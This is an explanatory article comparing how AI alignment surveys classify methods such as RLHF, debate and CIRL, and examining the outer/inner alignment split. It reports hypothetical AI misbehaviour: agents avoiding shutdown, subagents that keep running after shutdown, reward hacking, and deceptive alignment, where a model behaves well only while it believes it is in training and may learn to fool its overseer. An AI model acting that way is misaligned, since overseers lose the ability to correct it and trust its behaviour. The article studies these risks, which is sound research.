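# Surveys of AI Alignment Approaches: How They Classify Methods and Where They Disagree

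## What do surveys of AI alignment classify, and how?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This definition follows *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a broad academic survey, which acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. Surveys differ over whose intentions count and how to state the target. *On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a conference survey, states it as agreement between how a person and a machine rank the same actions.

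Such work is needed because designers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a stand-in, such as a numerical reward or the approval of human raters. The system may then score well on the stand-in but fail at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Even when the training signal is correct, the system may learn a different goal and pursue it competently in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralization. Ji and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to run to the end of each level and often ignored the coin once researchers had moved it.

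Methods for preventing or detecting such failures have multiplied, and so have surveys that classify them. Sotala and Yampolskiy published an extensive survey in 2014. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reported that the field had grown significantly and offered a more recent guide to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that equal or exceed human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. New surveys were still appearing in August 2026, and their headings rarely match the older ones. Some of this mismatch reflects real disagreement about alignment, but a good deal of it arises because surveyors classify different things and ask different questions about them.

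### Six methods to sort

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of answers. Annotators say which of two answers they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the model before this step.

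Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written constitution, replaces the human annotator's judgement in RLHF with a model's. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model criticises its own outputs against explicit principles and developers use the results as training data. Wang and colleagues present it mainly as a way to reduce the resources needed for training, since RLHF requires a large set of hand-labelled answers and at least three language models in memory at once.

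In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, usually a person, decides which made the better case. The method aims to let the judge follow an argument about a question too hard to answer unaided, and to have each system expose the other's deceptions. *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (2026) mentions only the second aim.

Adversarial training expands a model's training data with inputs designed to make the model fail, so that it learns to behave properly on them. In red teaming, people or other models look for such inputs by deliberately attacking the system.

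Activation steering pushes a model's output towards or away from some trait without changing the model's weights. While the model is producing an answer, an engineer adds a chosen direction to its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) mentions it as a technique that can change behaviour substantially with negligible computation.

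Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that a person can name each feature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists sparse autoencoders among methods for giving explanations that people can understand.

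Even these six are hard to classify together. An autoencoder changes nothing in the model under study, so it doesn't fit naturally in a list of ways to train models. Debate can supply a training signal, but people could also use it just to check an answer.

### The unit, the question and the categories

Every classification starts by choosing a unit, the kind of thing to sort. Hjørland's *Classification*, an encyclopedia entry on classification theory, allows the unit to be a physical object, person, process, idea or concept. Surveys of alignment likewise classify many different kinds of things.

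Everitt and colleagues group problems into clusters, including value specification (getting an AGI to work towards the right goals) and corrigibility (whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also sorts problems, but for machine learning generally, and alignment is only one of its four problems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups AI safety problems under robustness, assurance and specification. Problems that nobody knows how to solve can appear in a list of problems but not in a list of methods, so a reader who has only a list of methods may get too optimistic a picture of the field.

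Anyone classifying methods has to decide where one stops and the next begins. Afdideh and colleagues give a candidate its own row in their table if a practitioner could select it independently and its profile on their six dimensions differs materially from every existing row. They arrive at 48 techniques. This rule is unusually explicit, but it makes the count depend on the dimensions chosen, because two techniques that differ only in respects outside the six dimensions would tend to end up in one row.

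Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, chose a larger unit, the whole plan. Each of his proposals includes a part meant to give the system the right objective and a part meant to make sure the system really adopts it. Debate, for instance, comes with "transparency tools" for inspecting the model. He then judges every plan on four points:

- outer alignment, or whether people would like a model that really optimized for the training objective
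- inner alignment, or whether training produces a model that is in fact trying to accomplish that objective
- training competitiveness, or whether a team with a reasonable lead could afford the procedure without throwing the lead away
- performance competitiveness, or whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do

These four criteria apply to every plan, so they don't sort the plans into classes. The plans also overlap. Five of the eleven have names that include relaxed adversarial training, which trains a model partly to reduce an overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

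Surveys can also classify goals. Ji and colleagues name four properties that an aligned system should have: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They relate these to four areas of research and practice, but the properties and areas do not match one to one. In their chart, adversarial training primarily serves robustness and secondarily controllability, while every form of governance they list serves all four properties.

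The hardest unit to identify is the research agenda, a line of work that spans several papers or groups with a shared aim or method. Everitt and colleagues mapped the connections between problems in different organisations' agendas. For three institutions, they had to infer the agenda from recent publications, which meant partly constructing the agendas they were classifying.

Once the unit is chosen, a classification needs a principle of division, which is the question used to place each item, such as "Which failure does it address?" or "When do developers apply it?" Some theorists insist on a single question at a time, while others allow several in succession. Marradi, whom Hjørland cites, points out that the order then matters, because dividing by property X and then by Y gives a different result from starting with Y.

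Wang and colleagues' survey divides methods for language models into three groups, based on reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate good example answers) and intervention at inference time, when the model is already in use. The first two groups are defined by training procedure and the third by when the method is applied, so the list mixes two ways of classifying methods. It would be clearer to separate methods that train the model from those that do not, then divide the training methods by procedure. The single list does little harm as long as readers do not assume that all three groups are defined by the same criterion.

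Hjørland notes that only some theories of classification require that categories exclude one another or that they together cover everything, although readers often assume both. Most alignment surveys do not claim to meet either condition. Hubinger says he has not covered all existing proposals. Afdideh and colleagues note that some techniques may span more than one category, and they exclude output filters and human review because these do not modify the model in the sense they intend. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) does not aim to fully cover work on mechanistic interpretability, inference-time defences or governance that does not use game theory.

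A survey can therefore be sound even if a method fits under two of its headings. Overlap becomes a serious defect when someone uses the headings to count, for example to work out what share of research goes into each kind of safety, because the totals then depend on how that person classified the doubtful cases.

### RLHF under three questions

Ji and colleagues classify RLHF under "learning from feedback", an area that they say corresponds approximately to outer alignment. RLHF fits there because it addresses badly specified objectives by replacing a hand-written reward with one that a model learns from people. The fit is imperfect, though, because their survey treats RLHF as a possible cause of the problem as well as a remedy, describing how inconsistent or biased annotators and an incomplete reward model can lead to reward hacking.

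Classifying methods by when developers apply them leaves out the failure each method addresses. RLHF is then a method that changes a model's weights after its initial training. It is grouped with constitutional training and separated from activation steering, which acts while the model is running. However, Afdideh and colleagues use "post-training" for any adaptation of an existing model, including changing the prompt or supplying retrieved documents, and they need a separate dimension, persistence, to distinguish permanent changes from temporary ones.

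Methods can also be classified by the evidence they use. This separates RLHF, which trains on human comparisons, from constitutional training, where a model makes the judgements by applying written principles. It brings debate closer to RLHF, at least when the judge is a person. Song's *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) is organized around how such evidence is made. Song criticizes much of the literature for following the optimization objective and treating data construction as implicit, and divides that construction into response synthesis, preference evaluation and preference instantiation (roughly, producing candidate answers, judging them, and turning the judgements into something a model can train on). RLHF and constitutional training would differ most visibly in preference evaluation. Wang and colleagues, who look at the optimization procedure, put both under reinforcement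 learning.

These placements can all be correct. One survey can list RLHF under outer alignment and another under reinforcement learning without disagreeing about RLHF. But the methods listed beside RLHF change with the question used to classify them, and that can matter in practice because a reader looking for alternatives will usually look there first.

### Who writes the surveys, and for what purpose

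Academic literature surveys start from published papers and try to organize them. Afdideh and colleagues began with 18 papers in twelve clusters and followed citations backwards and forwards from there. They added software documentation and developer reports because new techniques often appear there months or years before they reach a journal. Any survey limited to formal publications will therefore lag behind current techniques, which is a considerable drawback in a field that changes this fast.

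Community reviews of research agendas come out of discussion among alignment researchers, much of it on websites such as the Alignment Forum, where Hubinger's overview began as a post. Reviewers tend to care more about whether a plan could succeed than about coverage. They also have to reconstruct other people's plans, often from scattered material. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that he chose the versions he analyzes and that the originators might not endorse them.

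Laboratories and official bodies write priority documents to recommend what work should happen next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, has seven headings under risk assessment alone, from audit techniques to the risk of losing control of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), another official document, covers alignment research and cites several papers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Academic papers can also set priorities. Hendrycks and colleagues call their research paper a roadmap and argue in it for what the field should work on.

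A survey's purpose affects how to interpret what it leaves out. When a game-theoretic survey omits most interpretability research, it is probably because the work does not fit the survey's framework. The same omission in a document that sets research priorities would more likely reflect a judgement that the work can wait.

The table lists eleven surveys, overviews and priority documents by year.

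| Year | Work | Unit sorted | Top-level categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Everitt and colleagues | Problem | Value specification; reliability; corrigibility; security; safe learning; intelligibility; societal consequences |
| 2020 | Hubinger | Whole proposal | Eleven proposals, judged on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Problem | Robustness; monitoring; alignment; systemic safety |
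| 2023 | Ji and colleagues | Area of research and practice | Learning from feedback; learning under distribution shift; assurance; governance |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues | Method | Reinforcement learning; supervised fine-tuning; inference-time alignment |
| 2025 | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Research priority | Include risk assessment; developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems |
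| 2026 | Song | Stage in making alignment data | Response synthesis; preference evaluation; preference instantiation |
| 2026 | *Positive Alignment* | Method | Include filtering and refusal; preference-based approaches; principled and structured approaches |
| 2026 | Afdideh and colleagues | Technique | Six dimensions: mechanism; goal; data requirements; persistence; scope; model type |
| 2026 | *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* | Strand of research | Preference diversity; alignment priority; temporal dynamics |
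| Undated | CSET | Problem | Robustness; assurance; specification |

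## How did the first overviews divide the field?

Most overviews written between 2018 and 2020 were about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in order to earn a reward or reach a goal. Some of these agents were programs that played video games, and others were hypothetical AGIs. The overviews barely covered large language models, which are now the usual subject of alignment surveys. They covered much of the same material, but there was no agreed way to divide it.

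### Problems as headings

Everitt and colleagues built their seven clusters from problems that appeared in more than one research agenda, then reused six as headings for proposed solutions. Under corrigibility, for example, the worry is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because shutdown makes it less likely to reach that goal. One proposed solution is to change the reward so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown. Another is to build an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen. A third is to run simulated ethics tests throughout the agent's operation so that people catch misbehaviour early.

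They also list cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) there, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Researchers used it to teach an agent acrobatic helicopter flight from a human pilot's actions, and the agent came to fly better than the pilot. In CIRL, the agent learns what a person wants while both act in the same environment. Because the agent is unsure of the reward, it can treat the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. It may still ignore the command if it expects the person to be mistaken, and Everitt and colleagues report a dispute over whether this is an advantage or a flaw.

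CIRL also appears in their section on value specification, since it is a way of learning the right goals. Other methods have no obvious place. "Boxing", which restricts a system's contact with the outside world, could limit the damage from almost any of the failures on the list, and it is listed under "Other".

Everitt and colleagues also describe five problems outside the clusters that had received less attention. One is subagents, helpers that an AGI creates and that may keep running after people shut the original down. Societal consequences have a cluster but no matching section of design ideas, and the survey discusses public policy instead. A more basic limitation is that headings such as corrigibility presuppose an agent with goals. The survey does report Eric Drexler's view that a collection of specialized tools could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent, but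 several of the headings would be less useful to a reader convinced by that view.

DeepMind's safety team sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that set out this division. Specification means defining what the system is for. Robustness means that the system stays within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means that people can monitor and control the system while it operates. The team claimed only that the three areas covered a wide enough spectrum to be useful for sorting current and future research.

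The team divided specification further into three types, in an account that Analytics India Magazine covered along with the rest of the post. The ideal specification is what people want, the design specification is what they build into the system (a reward function, for instance), and the revealed specification is the goal that best describes what the system ends up doing. The distinction helps locate the mistake in an example that Everitt and colleagues mention, where a boat-racing agent's design specification did not match the ideal one. Its designers wanted it to win races, but they gave it a subtly wrong reward, and it went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead.

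The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. Its reward was correct, so the gap is between the design and revealed specifications, which makes the failure a specification problem. But the failure appeared only after researchers moved the coin, and coping with changed conditions belongs to robustness. Specification and robustness therefore overlap at goal misgeneralization, one of the main concerns in later surveys. The three areas cover only technical work, so they also leave out laws, institutions and competition between developers.

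### Methods in one formal framework

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) sorted methods instead of problems. It mainly covered specification and methods based on expected utility maximization, in which an agent picks the action whose outcomes score best on average by some measure of value. Most approaches at the time fit this framework and learned from human data.

The main division is by what the algorithm produces. Value learning produces an explicit reward function, which a second stage of training maximizes. Imitation-based methods produce a policy (a rule for choosing actions) without representing what people value. Carroll thinks a correct reward function would probably generalize better to new situations and make it relatively easy to exceed human performance. But optimization can turn a small mistake in the learned reward into a catastrophic failure. Plain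 imitation avoids much of this danger, but it can't surpass the person it copies. Some researchers argued that economic pressure would therefore push people towards unsafe systems that could exceed human performance.

Carroll also compares the methods by training signal, assumptions about the human, and scalability. The table gives these assessments as of 2018.

| Method | Output | What the person supplies | Assumption about the person | Doubt about scaling |
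|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward | Demonstrations | Acts almost optimally | Some tasks are too hard to demonstrate |
| Inverse reward design | Reward | A stand-in reward for particular training environments | Can write a nearly optimal reward for those environments | Heavy computation, so only simple grid worlds so far |
| Learning from preferences | Reward | Choices between clips of behaviour | Judges the clips almost optimally | Needs a great deal of human feedback |
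| Imitation learning | Policy | Demonstrations | Behaves in an aligned way | Copes poorly with new situations |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Policy | Ways of splitting hard tasks and combining the answers | Splits and combines well, given help with the parts | Alignment must survive every round of imitation |
| Debate | Policy | Verdicts on who won | Can tell which side is truthful | Debaters may exploit the judge's biases |

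Debate fits awkwardly among the imitation methods, because the debaters train to win, not to copy anyone. Carroll puts it there partly because it would need models trained to imitate people, which would spare real judges some of the work. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate that same year, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as a way of scaling up learning from preferences.

After separating the methods, Carroll describes them all as versions of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats alignment as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward can be written R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total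 reward.

Learning from preferences, the ancestor of today's RLHF, becomes a game with a particular sequence of moves. The robot shows the person two clips of behaviour, chosen to be as informative as possible, and the person picks one. The robot updates its belief about θ, repeats the procedure and acts to maximize the reward it has inferred. To make the update, it needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which says that people tend to pick the better option and do so more reliably when the difference is large:

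P(person picks clip A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Carroll illustrates a bad reward with a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for the amount of dirt it collects, it may learn to dump the dirt and collect it again. Suppose the robot starts out assigning a probability of one half to each of two possibilities, that the person values collected dirt or that the person values a clean floor. Clip A shows the robot cleaning the floor once, and clip B shows it dumping the dirt and collecting it again. B is worth one unit more than A if the person values collected dirt, and one unit less if the person values a clean floor.

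The person picks A. The formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.27 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second, so the robot now gives the clean floor a probability of 0.73. A second answer of the same kind would raise this to about 0.88.

One advantage of the reduction is that it states the assumption about human behaviour as a single formula, which critics can attack. If people choose by some other rule, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from their answers, and more data won't necessarily solve this. Carroll cites a proof that nobody can recover both a person's goals and their way of choosing from behaviour without further assumptions. For instance, a lost game of chess is consistent with both a weak player who wanted to win and a strong player who wanted to lose.

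The common framework also makes it easier to see what each method leaves unused. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as though there were no robot to teach, even though both would benefit if the person taught it. Carroll mentions methods that let the robot ask questions. In full CIRL, the person can also demonstrate something that earns less reward but gives the robot more information.

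However, the reduction makes some methods look safer or more alike than they are. In the game, the robot is uncertain about θ, which gives it a reason to accept shutdown. The preference-learning method that Carroll describes applies standard reinforcement learning to an estimate of the reward. Nothing in that procedure ensures that the finished agent is uncertain about the estimate, so describing the method as CIRL doesn't mean that CIRL's argument for deference applies to it.

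The game also has only one robot. When Carroll recasts debate, a single player R produces both the arguments and the counter-arguments, so the competition that was supposed to expose lies is no longer a separate part of the game. The distinction between learning a reward and copying a policy fades too, since imitation counts as a solution only if we assume that copying the person will earn a high reward. Earlier in the survey, that distinction determined which methods might amplify small errors.

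Carroll acknowledges other limits. Solving the game directly requires strong assumptions about the person, including that they have full information, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of available actions. The framework also does not properly account for people's limited time and mental capacity. Interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders do not fit naturally into it, because inspecting the robot is not one of the moves in the games Carroll describes.

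Other overviews from the period also covered interpretability only briefly. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* barely mentions it or adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), because its author had not followed those fields closely enough to summarize them. The omission was not a judgment of their importance. Everitt and colleagues gave interpretability one paragraph.

### Intentions, competence and numbers

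Carroll cites a definition from Paul Christiano that had become fairly popular. It counts a system as aligned with a person if the system is trying to do what that person wants, so one that tries to help but makes a mistake is incompetent rather than misaligned.

Christiano made the distinction the starting point of a tree of subproblems, which he presented in a 2019 talk and shared in *AI alignment landscape*. The tree divides the broad goal of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI, then divides each branch further. He highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time, so the tree also showed how his work fitted into the whole.

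According to a summary written for the *Alignment Newsletter* and posted under the talk, the tree includes an "alignment tax", the extra technical cost of making a system safe, for alignment but not for competence. The summary also notes that adversarial training and transparency can count as alignment, but only when researchers use them to make the system's motivation reliable. Using them to make its skills more reliable would be work on competence. DeepMind's scheme has no such boundary, since robustness covers dangerous behaviour regardless of the system's motivation.

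Policy work appears twice in the tree, as a way to help society pay the alignment tax and as a way to handle the consequences of AI. The newsletter's author noted that one activity can serve both purposes. For example, concerns about publishing GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gave researchers time to develop detectors for synthetic text and prompted developers to coordinate on when to withhold models. The tree's lower levels focus on systems that learn, and the author was unsure whether even the upper levels would suit other kinds of AI, such as powerful systems based on deduction.

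The definition also refers to only one system and one person. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought this left out much of the danger. They expected that once one person could hand tasks to one powerful system, other people would want a share of the control and developers would have reasons to sell copies, so a world with many people and many systems could follow quickly. They compared the possible result to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which arose from interactions between competing traders' algorithms.

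"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES) sorts research into four classes, according to whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems. Within each class it distinguishes three human abilities: comprehension (understanding how a system works and what it will do), instruction (telling it what to do) and control (stopping or correcting it when the first two fail). Unplugging a machine counts as control because it overrides the machine's instructions.

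Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" to "alignment" because it extends more easily to groups. Aligning one system with one person has a fairly clear meaning, but with several systems it is unclear whether each should be aligned with its own user or whether their combined behaviour should be acceptable.

The grid works well for some methods. Sparse autoencoders would come under comprehension, and learning from preferences is listed under instruction for one person and one system. RLHF as developers now practise it is harder to place, because many annotators supply the comparisons. Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as one person if it is unified enough for a system to model it that way, but they leave open when this is justified. RLHF's class could therefore depend on how much the annotators agree.

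The report examines 29 research directions. Twelve fall under one person and one system and only four under many people and many systems, although the report stresses the latter situation. This is partly because the report places a direction that contributes to several parts of the grid in the earliest relevant one, and the grid starts with one person and one system. The uneven count is therefore weak evidence of where research was lacking.

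The order of the grid reflects Critch and Krueger's expectation that discoveries about one person and one system will help with the more complicated cases. But a breakthrough can make those cases harder if it leads to the release of many systems before anyone understands how they will interact. Critch and Krueger therefore discuss the possible side effects of every research direction. Better interpretability tools, for example, might help engineers build much more complex systems, and the tools might then fail on the most dangerous ones.

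ARCHES is limited by design to risks to human survival. It leaves out smaller catastrophes, weapons that AI might help to develop, and futures in which people survive but do not flourish. It also avoids the question of what would count as beneficial AI, on the grounds that people can agree more easily on avoiding extinction.

### The missing standard list

By the middle of 2020, there were several incompatible lists of the main approaches to alignment. In June of that year, a writer preparing a comparison of high-level approaches asked members of an online forum what the approaches were, explaining that there was no standard agreement on which to list or how to divide them. The writer's own first attempt listed three: iterated distillation and amplification, inverse reinforcement learning, and building an agent around a decision theory that would lead it to act in people's interests.

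The replies did not agree on a list. Several people objected to the third entry, arguing that every agent has some decision theory and that researchers had studied the subject to understand agency better, not to install a theory in a machine. One suggested sorting approaches by different questions, such as whether an approach requires the AI to model humans and whether it tries to reveal how the AI works internally. Another pointed to Hubinger's eleven proposals, but the writer found that these explained each plan without grouping them. Others recommended the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, which covers the field one organization at a time. The writer renamed two entries and added brain emulation, ending with four.

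The forum comments show that people who followed the subject closely disagreed about more than names, though there are too few comments to show what the whole field thought. Some people meant a procedure for training a system, and others meant a programme of basic research that might eventually lead to one. To include both, a single list had to treat a scientific question as if it were a finished design, which is what the objectors had noticed about the decision-theory entry.

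### What later surveys kept

DeepMind's three headings lasted best. CSET used all three in its account of AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a heading close to DeepMind's wording of seven years earlier, "Specification & Validation: Defining the system's purpose", but places it within a chapter on developing trustworthy systems. Ji and colleagues made assurance one of their four areas, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept robustness as a top-level problem. DeepMind has since added another division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which separates measures that try to make the model aligned, such as better oversight and robust training, from security measures, such as monitoring and access control, that should limit harm even if the model is misaligned.

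Later overviews kept fewer of the headings that assumed a goal-directed agent. Everitt and colleagues gave corrigibility its own cluster in 2018, but it is not a top-level heading for Hendrycks, Ji, Wang or Song and their colleagues. None of these four groups closely follows Carroll in using CIRL as a common framework, though his comparison by training signal resembles Song and colleagues' interest in how developers produce and judge alignment data. His division between learning a reward and copying behaviour also roughly matches Wang and colleagues' separation of reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning.

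None of these later surveys used the ARCHES grid for their top-level categories. The closest match is the heading "preference diversity" in the 2026 game-theoretic survey, which covers alignment with many people but does not sort by the number of AI systems.

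## Does the split into outer and inner alignment hold up?

DeepMind's distinction between ideal, design and revealed specifications identifies two places where a system can go wrong. The reward can fail to match what people want, or the system's goal can fail to match the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the usual names for these two problems, outer alignment and inner alignment, though its definition of inner alignment is narrower than the one many later writers use.

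The split works well for comparing complete plans for building safe AI and for explaining failures when the reward is a fixed rule in a computer program. It is much less reliable for systems trained on people's judgements. It is also a poor list of goals, because a system might turn out well without achieving either outer or inner alignment.

### Optimizers inside trained models

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. They give a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs and chose one that worked, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Since the definition depends on the algorithm inside the system, nobody can tell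 whether a system is an optimizer just by watching what it does.

Training always involves at least one optimizer, usually gradient descent, which searches for network weights that do well by some measure. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the measure the base objective. A network trained for a task like classifying images usually does no searching of its own. But gradient descent could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as a counterpart to "meta") and the standard it uses to pick plans its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

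Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good performance during training. The outer alignment problem is to remove the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to remove the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second gap with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives then give the same reward throughout training:

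O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent goes to a door if it learned O_base and to the red objects if it learned O_alt. In the second case, it may navigate just as skilfully as before. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "pseudo-aligned" when its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in every situation it might meet later.

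They worry most about deceptive alignment, a kind of pseudo-alignment in which the mesa-optimizer understands the base objective but pursues it only as a means to some other goal, for instance so that training will leave that goal unchanged. Adding blue doors to the training mazes would probably correct the agent that likes red things, but it might not change a deceptive agent, which would go to the right door as long as it believed it was in training.

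The paper is mainly conceptual and offered limited evidence that mesa-optimizers would arise. Hubinger and colleagues pointed to an agent whose designers had built in planning, and to experiments in which networks had learned optimization algorithms. They also compared training to evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness but produced humans, who make plans and sometimes decide not to have children. They did not expect this analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

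They also acknowledged that internal search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal. This is a serious problem for the definition, because a network could perhaps pursue a harmful goal competently through many learned habits, with no search at all. It would then have no mesa-objective, so the inner alignment problem as defined in 2019 would not cover it.

### The 2020 revision

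Hubinger tried to repair the terms in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), after seeing a lot of confusion about them. He arranged them as a set of implications, in which solving the problems on the left solves the one on the right:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

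People ultimately care about impact alignment, which means that the agent does not take actions we would judge to be bad or catastrophic. The other definitions rely on the agent's behavioral objective, which is the goal a perfect observer would infer from its behavior. An agent is intent aligned if people would find flawless pursuit of that goal acceptable. It has capability robustness if it pursues the goal well even in unfamiliar situations. It has objective robustness if flawless pursuit of the goal would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective.

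In this version, inner alignment is only one way to get objective robustness, and it applies only to mesa-optimizers. If the maze agent has no internal search and follows a learned habit of moving towards red, it has no mesa-objective under the 2019 definitions, so it cannot have a misaligned one. Under the revision, it lacks objective robustness. This is a more sensible diagnosis because the danger to people is the same whether or not the agent searches internally.

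The revision also says explicitly that outer and inner alignment together are not enough for safety. They produce an agent with an acceptable goal, but the agent may still pursue it badly. Under the revised definition, an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. Maximizing paperclips fails this test because more data would not make it a better goal.

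Commenters on the post raised several difficulties. One was that a model could achieve a perfect score by memorizing the right answer to every input it receives. It is hard to see why such a model would be intent aligned, and if it isn't, no objective could be outer aligned. Another commenter imagined a robot whose objective is to win at chess. A weak robot makes good moves, but a much stronger one with the same objective might work out how to drug its opponent's tea, so whether we call the objective safe depends on how powerful we assume the robot is. The post also did not at first define an aligned objective. When a commenter asked, Hubinger referred to his definition of outer alignment, which relied on intent alignment, and he changed the wording again after a comment pointed out that this was circular.

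The *Alignment Newsletter* raised a broader doubt. It predicted that performance would improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. If that is right, we often won't be able to say whether a model failed because it had the wrong goal or because it pursued the right one badly.

### Comparing complete plans

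Hubinger put the split to practical use in his overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He thought that much of the literature on individual proposals concentrated on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment, and that it offered few direct comparisons. Five of the eleven proposals use amplification, in which a model learns from a person who is working with the model's help. The other six are:

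- reinforcement learning with transparency tools
- microscope AI, in which people study a trained model to learn what it knows
- STEM AI, which confines a model to scientific and technical problems
- narrow reward modelling, which learns a reward for a limited task
- recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people to judge other systems
- debate with transparency tools

Two of the amplification proposals, both of which use imitative amplification, show why the split is useful. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with access to a model, and developers train the model to imitate their joint answers. They then repeat the process with the improved model. In the limit, the model would imitate an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Outer alignment therefore depends on whether such a tree would give answers we'd want, which depends on who the people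 are and how they behave.

The two proposals differ in how they prevent the model from acquiring some other goal. With intermittent oversight, a person working with an earlier copy of the model periodically inspects the new one for deception or other dangerous behaviour. With relaxed adversarial training, developers train the model directly to reduce the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Hubinger assesses each proposal in words, without numerical scores. The table summarizes his assessments of these two and of the reinforcement learning proposal, where developers train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation.

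| Proposal | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Depends on which behaviour does best in the training environment | Checks before release may catch simple wrong goals but would probably miss deception | Realistic environments could be very expensive | The environment must reward every skill that people want |
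| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Depends on the people in the tree | Inspections must catch deception before the model learns to hide it | Models may be too opaque to pass inspection | Depends on whether people can split hard tasks into easier ones |
| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Same as above in the ideal limit | Training discourages deception throughout, but the model may learn to fool the overseer | Needs more oversight, but trains the model to pass it | Same as above |

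The two amplification proposals have the same entry for outer alignment but quite different entries for inner alignment, so someone who asked only whether the training objective was good would miss the difference. However, the two are equal on outer alignment only in theory. Hubinger notes that they might behave quite differently when the training data are finite, as they always are.

Debate can be split in a similar way. The training objective is to win the judge's verdict, so the outer alignment question is whether we would like a system that really wanted to win debates. That depends on whether honest argument is the best way to win or a skilled debater could do better by exploiting the judge's biases. Even if honesty wins, training might produce a debater that has some other goal and argues honestly only while doing so is useful. A better judge would not necessarily solve this inner alignment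 problem, so Hubinger's version of the proposal adds transparency tools.

The competitiveness questions are also separate. Judges' time may make debate too expensive to use in training. A system that argues well about difficult questions may still be unable to do work that requires controlling a robot. The four criteria are useful because they stop us from treating a solution to one of these problems as a solution to the others.

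### A survey organized around the split

*Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) groups methods for aligning language models under the headings of outer alignment, inner alignment and mechanistic interpretability. It covers adversarial attacks and alignment evaluation in separate chapters.

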